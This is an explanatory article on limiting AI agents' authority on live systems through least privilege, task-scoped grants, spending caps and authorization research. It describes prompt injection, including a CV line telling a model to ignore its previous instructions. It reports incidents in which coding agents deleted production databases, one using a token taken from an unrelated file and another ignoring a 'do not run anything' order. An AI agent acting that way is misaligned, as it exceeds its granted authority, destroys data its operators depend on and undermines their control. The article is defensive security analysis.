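# Least-privilege permissions, pause rights and financial limits for AI agents on live systems

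## What it means to give an agent permission to act

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that the model's outputs cause actions. Its operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and decides what it may do. A customer-service agent, for example, might look up an order, refund it and email the buyer without an employee being involved. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) distinguishes generative AI, which produces text and images for people to use, from agentic AI, which can act without a person in between. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), published this guidance jointly with five partner agencies and noted at the time that organisations increasingly build agentic systems into "mission-critical environments". On a live system, one that customers and suppliers already depend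 on, a mistaken action takes effect at once.

Operators can keep such mistakes small in several ways. Permissions determine which actions the agent can take, and limits on money and prices restrict how far each action can go. An operator may let the agent pause a process, such as payments to sellers, and will also want a way to pause the agent itself. An operator can set any of these controls too loosely or too tightly. With no limit on refunds, an agent can empty an account, but if it can't issue any, a buyer with a broken lamp has to wait until Monday for a refund.

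In a hypothetical online marketplace, independent sellers list goods and the marketplace collects the buyers' money. Its AI agent can read orders, issue refunds, change prices and pause settlement, the step that pays sellers what they are owed. The operator limits each refund to $200 and total refunds to $2,000 in any 24 hours. The agent may set a price within 10% of a reference price, but never below cost. It may pause settlement for at most 60 minutes, which delays payments but doesn't cancel them.

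### How a model's output becomes an action

Suppose a buyer writes that a $60 lamp arrived broken. The software around the model sends it the buyer's message and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model can only request a refund, which it does by returning a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with stated arguments. Here, the call names a refund function and gives the order number and the amount, 60. Ordinary code reads the request, runs the function and sends the result back to the model as text. This cycle repeats until the model returns a response with no tool call, which is its final reply.

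Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, summarizes the arrangement as "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same arrangement, and its sample tools include one for refunding lost orders.

An agent can issue the refund because the operator's code holds a credential, which is a key, token or card that a system accepts as proof of authority to act. Here the credential is a key to the payment company's system, and the code attaches it to the request. The payment company checks the key and pays. It cannot see the conversation, so it cannot tell a refund that an employee chose from one that resulted from a misread email. The key need not pass through the model, which receives only the tool's description and its results.

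An operator can check an agent's request before carrying it out. Code that receives a call for a $60 refund can run it, refuse it or hold it for a person to review. Some tools don't allow this check. Anthropic runs web search and a few others on its own servers, and the operator's software usually sees those calls only after they have finished. Refunds and price changes normally go through the operator's own code, which can check them first.

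### Ability, instruction and permission

An agent's abilities, instructions and permissions are distinct but easily confused. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) lists "goals, constraints and permissions" as separate things for people to set, and in practice they do not always match.

An agent's ability to act depends on its tools and credentials. If the marketplace's payment key works for refunds of any size and nothing else blocks them, the agent is able to refund $5,000. Instructions are text, made up of the operator's standing directions and the current request. "Never refund more than $200" is an instruction when it appears in that text. It is a soft limit, which holds only if the model follows it, whereas a hard limit is applied by other software whatever the model does. A permission is a rule, enforced by some system, that lets the agent take a given action within given bounds.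 Neither an operator's unspoken intention to allow less nor a line in a staff handbook is a permission.

Suppose the marketplace's payment key and pricing system have no built-in limits, and separate software applies the operator's limits.

| Proposed action | Do the tools and credentials suffice? | Did the operator ask for it? | Do the permissions allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $60 for a broken lamp | Yes | Yes | Yes |
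| Refund $450 for a broken sofa | Yes | Yes, under a general direction to refund broken goods | No, the ceiling is $200 |
| Cut a price by 8% in a week when the operator has asked for no changes | Yes | No | Yes, if the new price covers cost |
| Refund $150 because a buyer's message falsely claims a manager's approval | Yes | No | Yes, if the day's total has room |
| Change a seller's bank details | No, the agent has no such tool | No | No |

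The $150 refund breaks no limit, but the money goes to someone who has no claim to it. A ceiling on refunds limits the loss when an agent acts on a bad reason, but it doesn't detect the bad reason.

A small incident in August 2026 shows a similar gap, though nobody was trying to cheat. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. Its user wanted the classes but had not explicitly approved that way of getting them. The gym had a rule about how far ahead people could book, but evidently no software enforced it against the method the assistant used.

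### Least privilege and its companions

Computer scientists worked out the basic rules for this kind of problem when they usually worried about many people sharing one machine. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles, three of which matter most for agents.

Least privilege is the principle that a program should hold only the authority its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The marketplace agent's task doesn't involve sellers' bank details, so it gets no tool for them. The time limit is easier to forget. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, restate it as a duty to remove any extra right immediately after the action that required it. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, describe an email agent asked to summarise a message.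 It doesn't need tools for sending, forwarding or deleting mail while it reads, and if it has them anyway, safety depends on the model not using them.

Complete mediation means that some mechanism checks every access to every object, not just the first access. The marketplace's $2,000 daily cap shows why a single check at login isn't enough. Ten refunds of $200 reach the cap, so an eleventh must fail even though it is identical to the others. To block it, the system has to check the day's total when the agent makes the eleventh call.

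Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses any action that no rule expressly allows. Saltzer and Schroeder favored this approach because it makes mistakes easier to notice. If designers leave a legitimate action off a list of allowed actions, the program fails at a task and somebody soon complains, whereas if they leave a harmful action off a list of forbidden ones, the program can take that action and ordinary use may never reveal the mistake. Their argument is sound about detection, but in a business, a customer may already have waited two days for a refund before complaining.

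In their 1975 glossary, Saltzer and Schroeder define a permission as a form of allowed access, such as permission to read as opposed to permission to write. A $5 refund and a $5,000 refund are both writes to the same ledger, so a useful permission for the marketplace agent has to specify amounts and time periods as well as the type of action.

Knowing which permissions a task needs is harder. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts agents with phone apps. An app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it requires, and an outsider can inspect the code to see whether the list is excessive. An agent has no fixed program to inspect. The paper gives the example of a request to comment on issue number 745 in GitLab, a service where programmers track their work. The agent should have access only to that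 page and its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs permission to comment. The least privilege has changed between the two requests, and the only evidence is a sentence in ordinary English. Resetting the agent between requests would be secure, but it would erase what the agent had learned from the first.

The marketplace operator can write rules in advance more easily than most, because refunds and price changes recur. Even so, an agent answering "where is my parcel?" has access to a refund tool it doesn't need for that question.

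### The confused deputy

Narrow permissions still leave room for a fault that Norm Hardy named in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) after an episode at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls his account "nearly true", with inessential details changed. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics in a file there, so the staff gave it permission to write to files in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission for SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

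The obvious fixes don't work well. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories, so the compiler couldn't refuse all such requests. Checking for the billing file by name would have protected only one of several sensitive files, and somebody would have had to update the check for every new one. The compiler's code was correct until the staff added the licence. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's permissions, with no way to indicate which it was relying on for a given file.

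Least privilege would have reduced the damage without removing the fault. If the compiler had held a licence for only the statistics file, it could not have touched the billing records, but a user could still have destroyed the statistics file by naming it as the output file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's authority over the object named on it. The user gives the compiler a ticket for the output file, the compiler holds a separate ticket for the statistics file, and it must present the relevant ticket whenever it writes. A user without a ticket for the billing records therefore cannot make the compiler write its output there.

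One of OpenAI's tips for developers has a similar effect, although OpenAI offers it as a way to reduce what the model has to do. If the software already knows which order a conversation concerns, the refund function should take the order number from the operator's code, not from the model. A buyer who writes about a lamp then can't get the agent to refund another customer's sofa, though he might still get a refund on the lamp that he isn't due.

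### Prompt injection

The marketplace agent is a deputy in Hardy's sense, because it holds the operator's authority to pay refunds but acts on messages from buyers who have no such authority. A buyer can get the agent to misuse that authority just by writing a persuasive sentence, which is easier than what the user at Tymshare had to do, which was to learn the name of a file.

Prompt injection, a term dating from 2022, occurs when an agent reads material containing text that the model treats as an instruction. David C's 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview, and the model does so. Security specialists call this form indirect because the candidate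 never had access to the system and only wrote a document that it later processed.

The underlying confusion is older than language models. Zhang and colleagues trace it to the basic design of digital computers, which store programs and data in the same memory, so that data can end up running as a program. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. David C, who calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy", argues that no equivalent fix exists for language models, because a model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and the operator's directions and the buyer's complaint arrive in the same stream. Training and clear labelling of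 outside material make an attack less likely to succeed, but he doubts that they will ever rule it out.

An operator also can't have the agent ignore every instruction it comes across, because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, agents depend on instructions they find along the way. A tool's documentation is meant to change how an agent uses the tool, and an agent summarising one GitLab issue may rightly go on to read a second issue that the first depends on. Such instructions differ from an attack in where the text came from and how far it changes the task. In the marketplace, "refund this order in full" has a different meaning in a supervisor's note than in a buyer's message.

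Iyer and Babu tested a provenance-based defence that hides a high-risk tool from the model until a trusted source, such as a confirmation from the user, has recorded that the action is authorised. On their own benchmark, injected text could not trigger the hidden tools, but the defence failed when they let the injected text forge the authorisation record. They say it also does not prevent misuse of a tool after a legitimate authorisation, or wrong arguments such as an inflated amount.

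David C therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker may gain direct use of any tool the agent has, and to constrain those tools with ordinary software. He also relays a stricter rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's own. The rule is attractive for an agent that reads email from strangers, but it goes too far for the marketplace agent. Buyers can't issue refunds, so the agent would lose its refund tool when it opened a complaint. The operator can instead limit how much money dishonest messages can cost. With the limits above, that is $200 for a single refund and $2,000 in any 24 hours, however many buyers try it.

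## How operators divide an agent's authority into separate permissions

An operator who lets an agent handle refunds still has to decide which orders it may refund, how much it may pay and what it may read. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists five levels at which an operator can narrow an agent's authority: the tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool it has picked, the arguments it passes, the data that comes back, and the authority that other agents inherit from it. Only 9 of the 35 developers in *The Perils of Agency* (2026) controlled both what data their agents could reach and which tools they could call.

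### The five levels

The simplest restriction is to hide a tool from the model. When a buyer asks "where is my parcel?", the operator's software can send the model the order-lookup tool and leave out the refund tool. Iyer and Babu give each tool a risk level and let the operator set how heavily risk counts against showing the tool. Giving risk more weight makes the agent safer but reduces the number of tasks it completes.

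An agent may be able to see a tool that it should not use at the current step. A buyer who asks about delivery might want a refund later in the same conversation, so the software may keep the refund tool visible to the agent but reject any refund call until the buyer has filled in the site's problem form. This check needs a record of the task's progress. The record should come from the operator's own systems, because if the model has misread the conversation, its account of the progress will probably be wrong too.

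Most of the financial risk is in a tool call's arguments, which name the order, the recipient and the amount. Common software for building agents doesn't check these by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, and found that all three let a developer choose which tools an agent gets but don't reauthorise each call using its actual values. If a developer gives an agent a payment tool and adds no checks, the agent can therefore pay any amount that the payment key allows.

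An operator can also trim what a tool returns. The marketplace agent needs to know what a buyer paid for a lamp, but not the buyer's home address. Even when each tool's output is trimmed, an agent can still infer more by combining several outputs. An assistant allowed to read a person's calendar, location, email and contacts can infer relationships that no single source reveals. Surapani and colleagues list possible remedies, such as tracking where each piece of information came from, but describe them as directions rather than settled answers.

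The last level concerns sub-agents, which an agent starts to do part of its work. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user had only asked it to read the invoices. The bank receives a valid credential and pays. To prevent this, each hand-off has to carry less authority than the one before it, along with a record of who asked for what.

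In *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), the software sets a ceiling on the coding agent's authority before the agent sees any text from the code repository or any tool output. Sub-agents can receive authority only within that ceiling, so a malicious comment the agent reads later can't raise it.

### Permissions by role and permissions by task

Companies usually give staff permissions by role, and many do the same for agents. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) warns that an agent without its own managed identity and tight role-based controls can read or change data that nobody meant it to access. Roles are easy to administer and easy for auditors to read, but they are coarse. A "support assistant" role has to cover every customer and every kind of complaint, though any one conversation involves one customer and usually one order.

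*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) shows how far an agent's access can exceed what its task needs. One common type of access token for GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, gives a coding assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. A token for reading only that repository would be enough for this task, but not if the user then asked for a fix to the code.

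Under task-based permissions, the agent starts with no permissions and receives a grant for each job. OpenFGA's *Task-Based Authorization*, a guide to an existing authorisation system, gives the example of letting an agent create a ticket in project X instead of in all projects. An operator who uses OpenFGA can also make a grant expire, limit it to a number of turns or tie it to one agent. *CreepScope* (2026) points out that every call an agent makes can be properly authorised while the grant stays open long after the work is done. Checks on individual calls will miss this fault, but expiry guards against it. For the marketplace, a task-based refund permission would cover one order and lapse when the complaint closes.

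Permissions granted for a single task take more work than permissions attached to a role. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) notes that they require software to manage tokens, complicate workflows, and can block legitimate functions when a policy contains an error. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes combining the two. The role sets the most an agent can ever hold, a classifier selects what the current task needs within that limit, and a separate list forbids dangerous combinations. This seems the better arrangement for an operator who already has roles. If the classifier misjudges a task, the agent gets too much or too little access for that task, but never more than its role allows.

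### MiniScope, PAuth and AgenTRIM

A person or program still has to work out which permissions a task needs. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) starts from OAuth, the standard that lets a person give one online service access to their account at another without handing over the password. OAuth divides access into scopes, which are named bundles of operations such as reading calendar events. Scopes overlap, with 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations available through more than one, so finding the narrowest set for a task takes some calculation.

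MiniScope first ranks the scopes. If scope B permits everything that scope A permits and more, B is broader. When the user makes a request, the agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make, and ordinary software solves this problem:

> minimise the sum of cost(v) · x(v) over all scopes v,
> so that at least one chosen scope permits each planned call

Here x(v) is 1 if the software chooses scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(v) is the number of operations that v permits. The software then asks the user for any scope the agent doesn't already hold, and the user can grant it once, for the session or permanently. Suppose the user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains the sentence "Delete this email after replying." Deleting needs a broader scope than the agent has, so the user sees a request for full access to the mailbox and can refuse it.

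Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, using requests written by a language model because few real ones are public. For comparison, they asked other language models to choose the least-privileged set of scopes. Proprietary models found it in 70–83% of cases and open-source models in 20–34%. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. They also ran MiniScope on the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services, and found six that requested more than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough, and those scopes allowed it to change and delete mail although its interface only supported reading.

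The comparison treats MiniScope's own output as correct, and that output depends on how the system weighs permissions. Under a simple count of operations, permission to delete a message weighs the same as permission to read one. The system also doesn't check the arguments of a call, so once a user has granted a scope for payments, it allows a payment of $5,000 as readily as one of $60. Zhu and colleagues chose this coarseness because they expect people to approve everything without reading when the questions are very detailed.

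*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) restricts the arguments an agent can pass in a call. In its system, PAuth, the user's request is itself the permission. Suppose the user writes, "if the balance of my Citi credit card is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account". The user signs the text so that the agent can't alter it, and both banks receive a copy. A language model at Chase translates the request into a short program, and ordinary code extracts from it the one call that Chase should expect, which the paper calls a slice. Here the slice is a transfer to Citi of a quarter of the card balance, provided the balance exceeds $1,000.

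When the agent asks Citi for the balance, Citi returns $1,200 with a signature and a note of where the figure came from. The agent has to attach the signed figure to its transfer request. Chase checks the signature, confirms that the balance is above $1,000, divides it by four and accepts a transfer of $300. If the agent tries to send $301, or to send $300 to John, Chase asks the user first.

The test set had 100 tasks in banking, messaging, office work, travel and shopping. It also had 634 improper calls that changed an amount or recipient, used the wrong tool or skipped a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls by referring them to the user. It let 71 of the tasks through without a question in their original wording, and all 100 after the researchers rewrote the vague ones. One of the other 29, a request to update next month's rent payment, didn't include the new rent.

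PAuth is precise only when the request is. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem and assume clear requests in the rest of the paper. Surapani and colleagues object that slicing a task can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may contain a request for a broader slice than the user intended. PAuth also suits an agent that works for the owner of the account. At the marketplace, however, the request comes from a buyer, who has no authority over the marketplace's money, and the operator's direction to refund broken goods doesn't specify an order or an amount. The operator therefore needs standing rules. Sharma and colleagues regard such rules as a complement to PAuth, because a $500 cap on payments doesn't entitle an agent to pay $499 when its user said $100.

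*AgenTRIM* (Betser et al., 2026) limits which tools an agent can use. Before the agent runs, the system works out and verifies what each tool does. During the task, it filters the tools at every step and checks calls against the state of the task. Betser and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a public collection of agent tasks and prompt-injection attacks, and report that it also withstood attacks hidden in tool descriptions. That would help an operator who buys tools from outside suppliers, since a tool described as only checking stock might also edit listings.

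The three systems can't be ranked from these results. MiniScope's main figures measure how small a set of scopes is, while PAuth's measure improper calls. Surapani and colleagues argue that anyone evaluating such a system should also report how often it refuses legitimate actions, how much work it makes for users and how long it delays them.

### Sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them

An operator can also set permissions according to how fully it could correct a mistake. Surapani and colleagues suggest narrow credentials and a log for low-risk reading, a check by the receiving service for medium-risk operations, and a person's approval for outside messages, payments, deletions and changes to permissions. Applied literally, this would require an employee to approve every $60 refund, and the marketplace would gain little from having an agent. Its operator instead lets the agent issue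 small refunds without approval because it can afford to lose those amounts.

The marketplace agent's other actions differ in how hard they are to undo, which the labels "read" and "write" don't show. A pause in settlement ends by itself, and the sellers get their money late. The operator can restore a price in a second but may have to honour orders placed in the meantime. A refund is hard to recover from a buyer who has spent it. Reading an address changes nothing in the database, but nobody can undo the disclosure if the agent passes the address to a stranger.

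A running total can take account of these differences. Among earlier work on priced access, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa list the Irreversibility Budget, a 2026 proposal that charges each effect of an agent's actions by its residual loss and sets a budget for a window of time. Residual loss is roughly what stays lost after any repair. As a formula, the rule is

> L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ ≤ B

where each L is the residual loss from one action in the window and B is the budget. If the next action would push the sum above B, the agent must stop until somebody authorises an exception.

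Suppose the marketplace sets B at $500 a day. The agent cuts a lamp's price by $5, and the operator expects 40 sales before anyone reviews the change, so the expected cost is $200. Refunds of $250 bring the total to $450. A further refund of $60 would bring it to $510, so it needs fresh authority even though it is within the limits on refunds. Separate caps on refunds and price cuts would have allowed it, because each covers only one kind of loss.

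The scores are the weak part of the budget because some harms are hard to price. The loss from a refund is obvious, but the loss from a price cut depends on future sales, and a leaked address has no agreed price. If the operator scores an action too low, the budget offers little protection against it. The software that calculates the scores should run outside the model, as it does in the Irreversibility Budget, because an agent tricked by an attack would also misjudge the harm.

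### The marketplace agent's policy, rule by rule

The operator can now write rules for what the marketplace agent may do. Software outside the model checks each call against these rules. It takes the proposed values from the agent and every other figure in the rules from the operator's records.

```
Refuse every call that no rule below allows.

RULE 1   look_up(order)
  allow if   order is the one this conversation concerns
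  return     item, price paid, delivery status, refunds so far
  withhold   buyer's address and card details

RULE 2   refund(order, amount)
  allow if   order is the one this conversation concerns
        and  the buyer has reported a problem with it
        and  amount > 0
        and  amount + earlier refunds on this order <= 200
        and  amount + earlier refunds on this order <= price paid
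        and  amount + all refunds in the last 24 hours <= 2,000
  pay to     the card that paid for the order

RULE 3   set_price(listing, price)
  allow if   price >= cost
        and  price >= 0.90 x reference price
        and  price <= 1.10 x reference price

RULE 4   pause_settlement(minutes)
  allow if   minutes > 0
        and  minutes + minutes paused in the last 24 hours <= 60

RULE 5   start_sub_agent(task, permissions)
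  allow if   the only permission requested is RULE 1, for this order
```

Rules 2 and 4 are stricter than the limits they come from because they cap totals. A $200 limit on each refund would let the agent refund a $450 sofa in three instalments, so Rule 2 applies the limit to the total refunded on an order. Rule 4 allows a total of 60 minutes of pauses in any 24 hours, because otherwise the agent could start a new pause whenever the last one ended.

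Suppose that a lamp has a reference price of $60 and cost the seller $57.

| Bad call | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Refund another customer's sofa during a conversation about the lamp | Rule 2: wrong order |
| Refund a buyer who only asked about delivery | Rule 2: no reported problem |
| Refund a $450 sofa as $200, $200 and $50 | Rule 2: the second instalment takes the order past $200 |
| Refund the same $60 lamp twice | Rule 2: the total exceeds the price paid |
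| Refund $150 when the last 24 hours' refunds stand at $1,900 | Rule 2: the total would reach $2,050 |
| Cut the lamp's price to $50 | Rule 3: the lowest price in the band is $54 |
| Cut the lamp's price to $55 | Rule 3: inside the band but below cost |
| Pause settlement for ten hours | Rule 4: more than 60 minutes |
| Start a sub-agent that can issue refunds | Rule 5: sub-agents may only look up the order |
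| Change a seller's bank details | The opening line: no rule allows it |

A buyer who falsely reports a broken lamp still gets a refund, up to the limits.

### When nobody knows what the task will need

The operator could write this policy because it knew the agent's jobs in advance. Suppose it now asks the agent to find out why lamp sales have fallen and fix the problem. The agent might need old prices, customer reviews, competitors' pages or permission to rewrite a listing, and it may not know which until it has looked. The main objection to least privilege for agents is that nobody knows the least authority an open-ended task needs until the task is nearly over. The operator has to guess, and risks either giving the agent a broad role again or leaving it unable to finish.

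A task may not have a single least set of permissions. An agent that has to compensate a buyer for a late delivery could refund $10 or take $10 off the next order. Either permission would be enough, and neither includes the other, so calling one "least" requires a judgement about which is more dangerous. MiniScope's designers built that judgement into its cost formula. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that they don't discuss whether the formula has only one best answer.

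Defenders of task-scoped grants reply that an agent can start with few permissions and ask for more as it learns. MiniScope works this way, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that an agent fill in missing details before it submits a task. If the user wants a report sent to the third address in a contacts file, the agent can look up the address, add it to the request and have the user confirm the new wording. That works when the missing detail is already in a file, but not when it is a decision that depends on an investigation, such as which price to change. The early ceiling for sub-agents has a similar drawback, because software that predicts a task's needs before reading anything is safe from injected text but has little information on which to base its prediction.

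I think the reply therefore succeeds only in part.

 

With task-scoped grants, an operator still can't know in advance which permissions an agent will need, but each missing permission becomes visible and goes to a person for approval. If that person is asked too often, they start approving requests out of habit.

Elastic least privilege, which Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose, tries to involve the agent's planner, the part that chooses the next action. The agent holds a small baseline of authority at all times. It can borrow more, for minutes at a time, within an envelope that its owner has set, and it pays for the loan from a budget that refills steadily. When a lease runs out or the budget reaches zero, the extra authority disappears. The planner sees what each option would cost and can hand back authority early to save money. The cost is

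> cost per minute = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

Each w measures the power of one borrowed permission, for instance 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. Each h starts at 1 and rises if the agent has made many recent requests. The multiplier s grows as the session approaches a forbidden combination, which in the paper's example is untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change things or send data out. The value of s is 1.5 when one of these is present and 3 when two are, and the system always refuses the third.

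In the worked example, a coding agent has read public issues, which are untrusted input. Reading the code uses 1 × 1.5, or 1.5 units a minute. Write access to a public repository adds 3 to the power and raises s to 3, so reading and writing together use 4 × 3, or 12 units a minute. An agent that requests both at the start and keeps them for 20 minutes uses 240 units. Over the same 20 minutes, an agent that starts with read access, requests write access only when it has a fix and gives it up after six minutes uses 93. These figures come from a simulation with parameters chosen to illustrate the idea.

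The budget limits how much extra authority an agent can hold and for how long, whatever the model does, provided the agent can act only through the system that issues its credentials. It doesn't limit harm in the same way, because an agent can leak a file in seconds. The paper therefore proposes forbidding irreversible actions outright or requiring approval for each use. The combination of permissions it forbids would also be a problem for the marketplace, where the agent reads strangers' messages, sees customers' records and pays out money. Withholding addresses and card details, as Rule 1 does, might keep the records from counting as sensitive, but somebody has to decide whether it does.

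*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents respond when a tool's privilege is shown as a cost. Eight models went through 544 scenarios, each with six tools that could do the job, three ordinary and three needlessly powerful. To change an employee's manager, for example, the agent could use the normal personnel form or write directly to the database. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, which gave the agent a reason to try a more powerful one. In some runs, each tool's description ended with a label such as "administer, cost 8/10", which the agent was free to ignore.

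The privilege labels made agents less likely to turn to a powerful tool before trying the ordinary ones, reducing the share of scenarios where this happened by up to 19.3 percentage points. Labels giving a typical response time had no such effect, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the change. On most models, though, the privilege labels mainly delayed the switch until each ordinary tool had failed once. They worked better alongside an instruction to use the least privilege necessary. In the best case, the share of scenarios that an agent completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. The agents in this experiment had no budget to spend and no borrowed authority to return, so the elastic scheme's leases and rising prices remain untested.

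## When permissions are too broad

An agent has excess authority when its credentials allow actions that its task doesn't need. If C is the set of actions that the credentials allow and N is the set that the task needs, then

> excess authority = the actions in C that are not in N
>
> missing authority = the actions in N that are not in C

An agent's permissions can be too broad and too narrow at the same time. Suppose the marketplace gave its agent a payment key that could change sellers' bank details but couldn't refund gift card purchases. The agent couldn't help a buyer who had used a gift card to pay for a broken lamp, yet it could send any seller's income to the wrong account by calling the wrong function.

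Excess authority can do harm without an attacker. The agent only has to be wrong about something, such as which of two databases is the live one. A rough estimate of the cost is

> expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

with one term for each action that the agent could take but doesn't need. Each p is the chance that the agent takes the action during the task, and each L is the loss that would follow. Injected text raises some of these chances, but so does a misleading error message or an out-of-date manual. An operator can't foresee every such cause. Removing the permission makes p zero whatever the cause would have been.

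### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026 (the date given in the AI Incident Database), a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for bookings and payments. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with the hosting company Railway. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted the next day.

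The agent was working on a routine task in staging, a separate environment where programmers try out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of disk storage. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web addresses for its services. The agent sent Railway one request containing the token, the volume's identifier and the name of the operation, `volumeDelete`. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume in nine seconds, without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production data and, according to Crane, its backups.

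| | What the staging task needed | What the agent could use |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Staging | Staging and production |
| Operations | Correcting a credential | Anything the token allowed, including deleting volumes |
| Files | Those for the task | Also an unrelated file containing a token |
| Time | The length of the task | A long-lived token |

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. The reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can write a plausible explanation afterwards whether or not it is accurate. It is better evidence of the agent's instructions. The agent quoted a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands" that the user hadn't requested, and Crane confirms that the rules it cited match Cursor's published prompt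 and his own project rules. The rule's purpose plainly covered the deletion, but its wording covered only commands for git, a program that tracks versions of code, and a request to delete a Railway volume isn't a git command.

Crane writes that Railway gave no warning of the token's power and that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. He concedes that this option wasn't obvious in the steps for creating a token, and that the easiest route gave PocketOS a token with access to its whole account. A token limited to staging would probably have prevented the deletion. But the limits Abdelwahab describes restrict how much of an account a token can reach, whereas Crane wanted a token that could only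 manage web addresses.

Reports of the data loss differ mainly because they date from different times. About 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that the newest backup he could restore was three months old. Customers had arrived at rental counters that Saturday morning, and the firms had no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes his later post of 27 April announcing that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab also writes that the customer has all its data back. According to Good Morning America (2026), both Crane and Railway's chief executive said the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact. The lasting loss therefore seems to have been small or nil, but the rental firms still had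 more than a day of disruption.

The deletion also made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable in its dashboard. Railway could recover the data because it keeps separate copies at another site in case of disasters such as a data-centre failure, but PocketOS couldn't restore those copies without Railway's help.

Before the incident, a deletion made through Railway's dashboard took effect after 48 hours and could be undone until then, while the same deletion made through the API was immediate. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to API deletions and has also delayed the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab promises to review how customers choose a token's scope. The delay makes a mistaken deletion reversible if somebody notices in time, but an agent with an account-wide token still has far more authority than it needs to change a web address.

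The delay also doesn't cover every way of destroying data. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer who had erased a production database with a SQL command asked for the same kind of recovery. A reply called the cases "two very different scenarios". The customer's command ran inside the database, so delaying the deletion of the underlying volume would not have stopped it.

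### Other deletions, and the trouble with counting them

An agent can destroy a live system using only the access it was given. Fortune (2026) reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to update a new website. Because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, the automation did not correctly distinguish live parts of the system from those that were safe to delete. Instead of removing only duplicates, the agent erased the production system, including a database with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support staff. He later wrote that he "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it both make and carry out the changes.

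Grigorev's agent needed permission to delete duplicates, but its permissions were too broad because they also covered the originals. An operator can prevent this by giving the agent a credential that works only on the duplicates. If the agent then mistakes an original for a duplicate and tries to delete it, the attempt fails with an error message.

Crane lists further cases from Cursor users, including an agent that ran more commands after its user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". He was in a dispute with Cursor when he compiled the list, so it is best used to find first-hand accounts. The same applies to lists from security companies, which may sell products meant to prevent such incidents.

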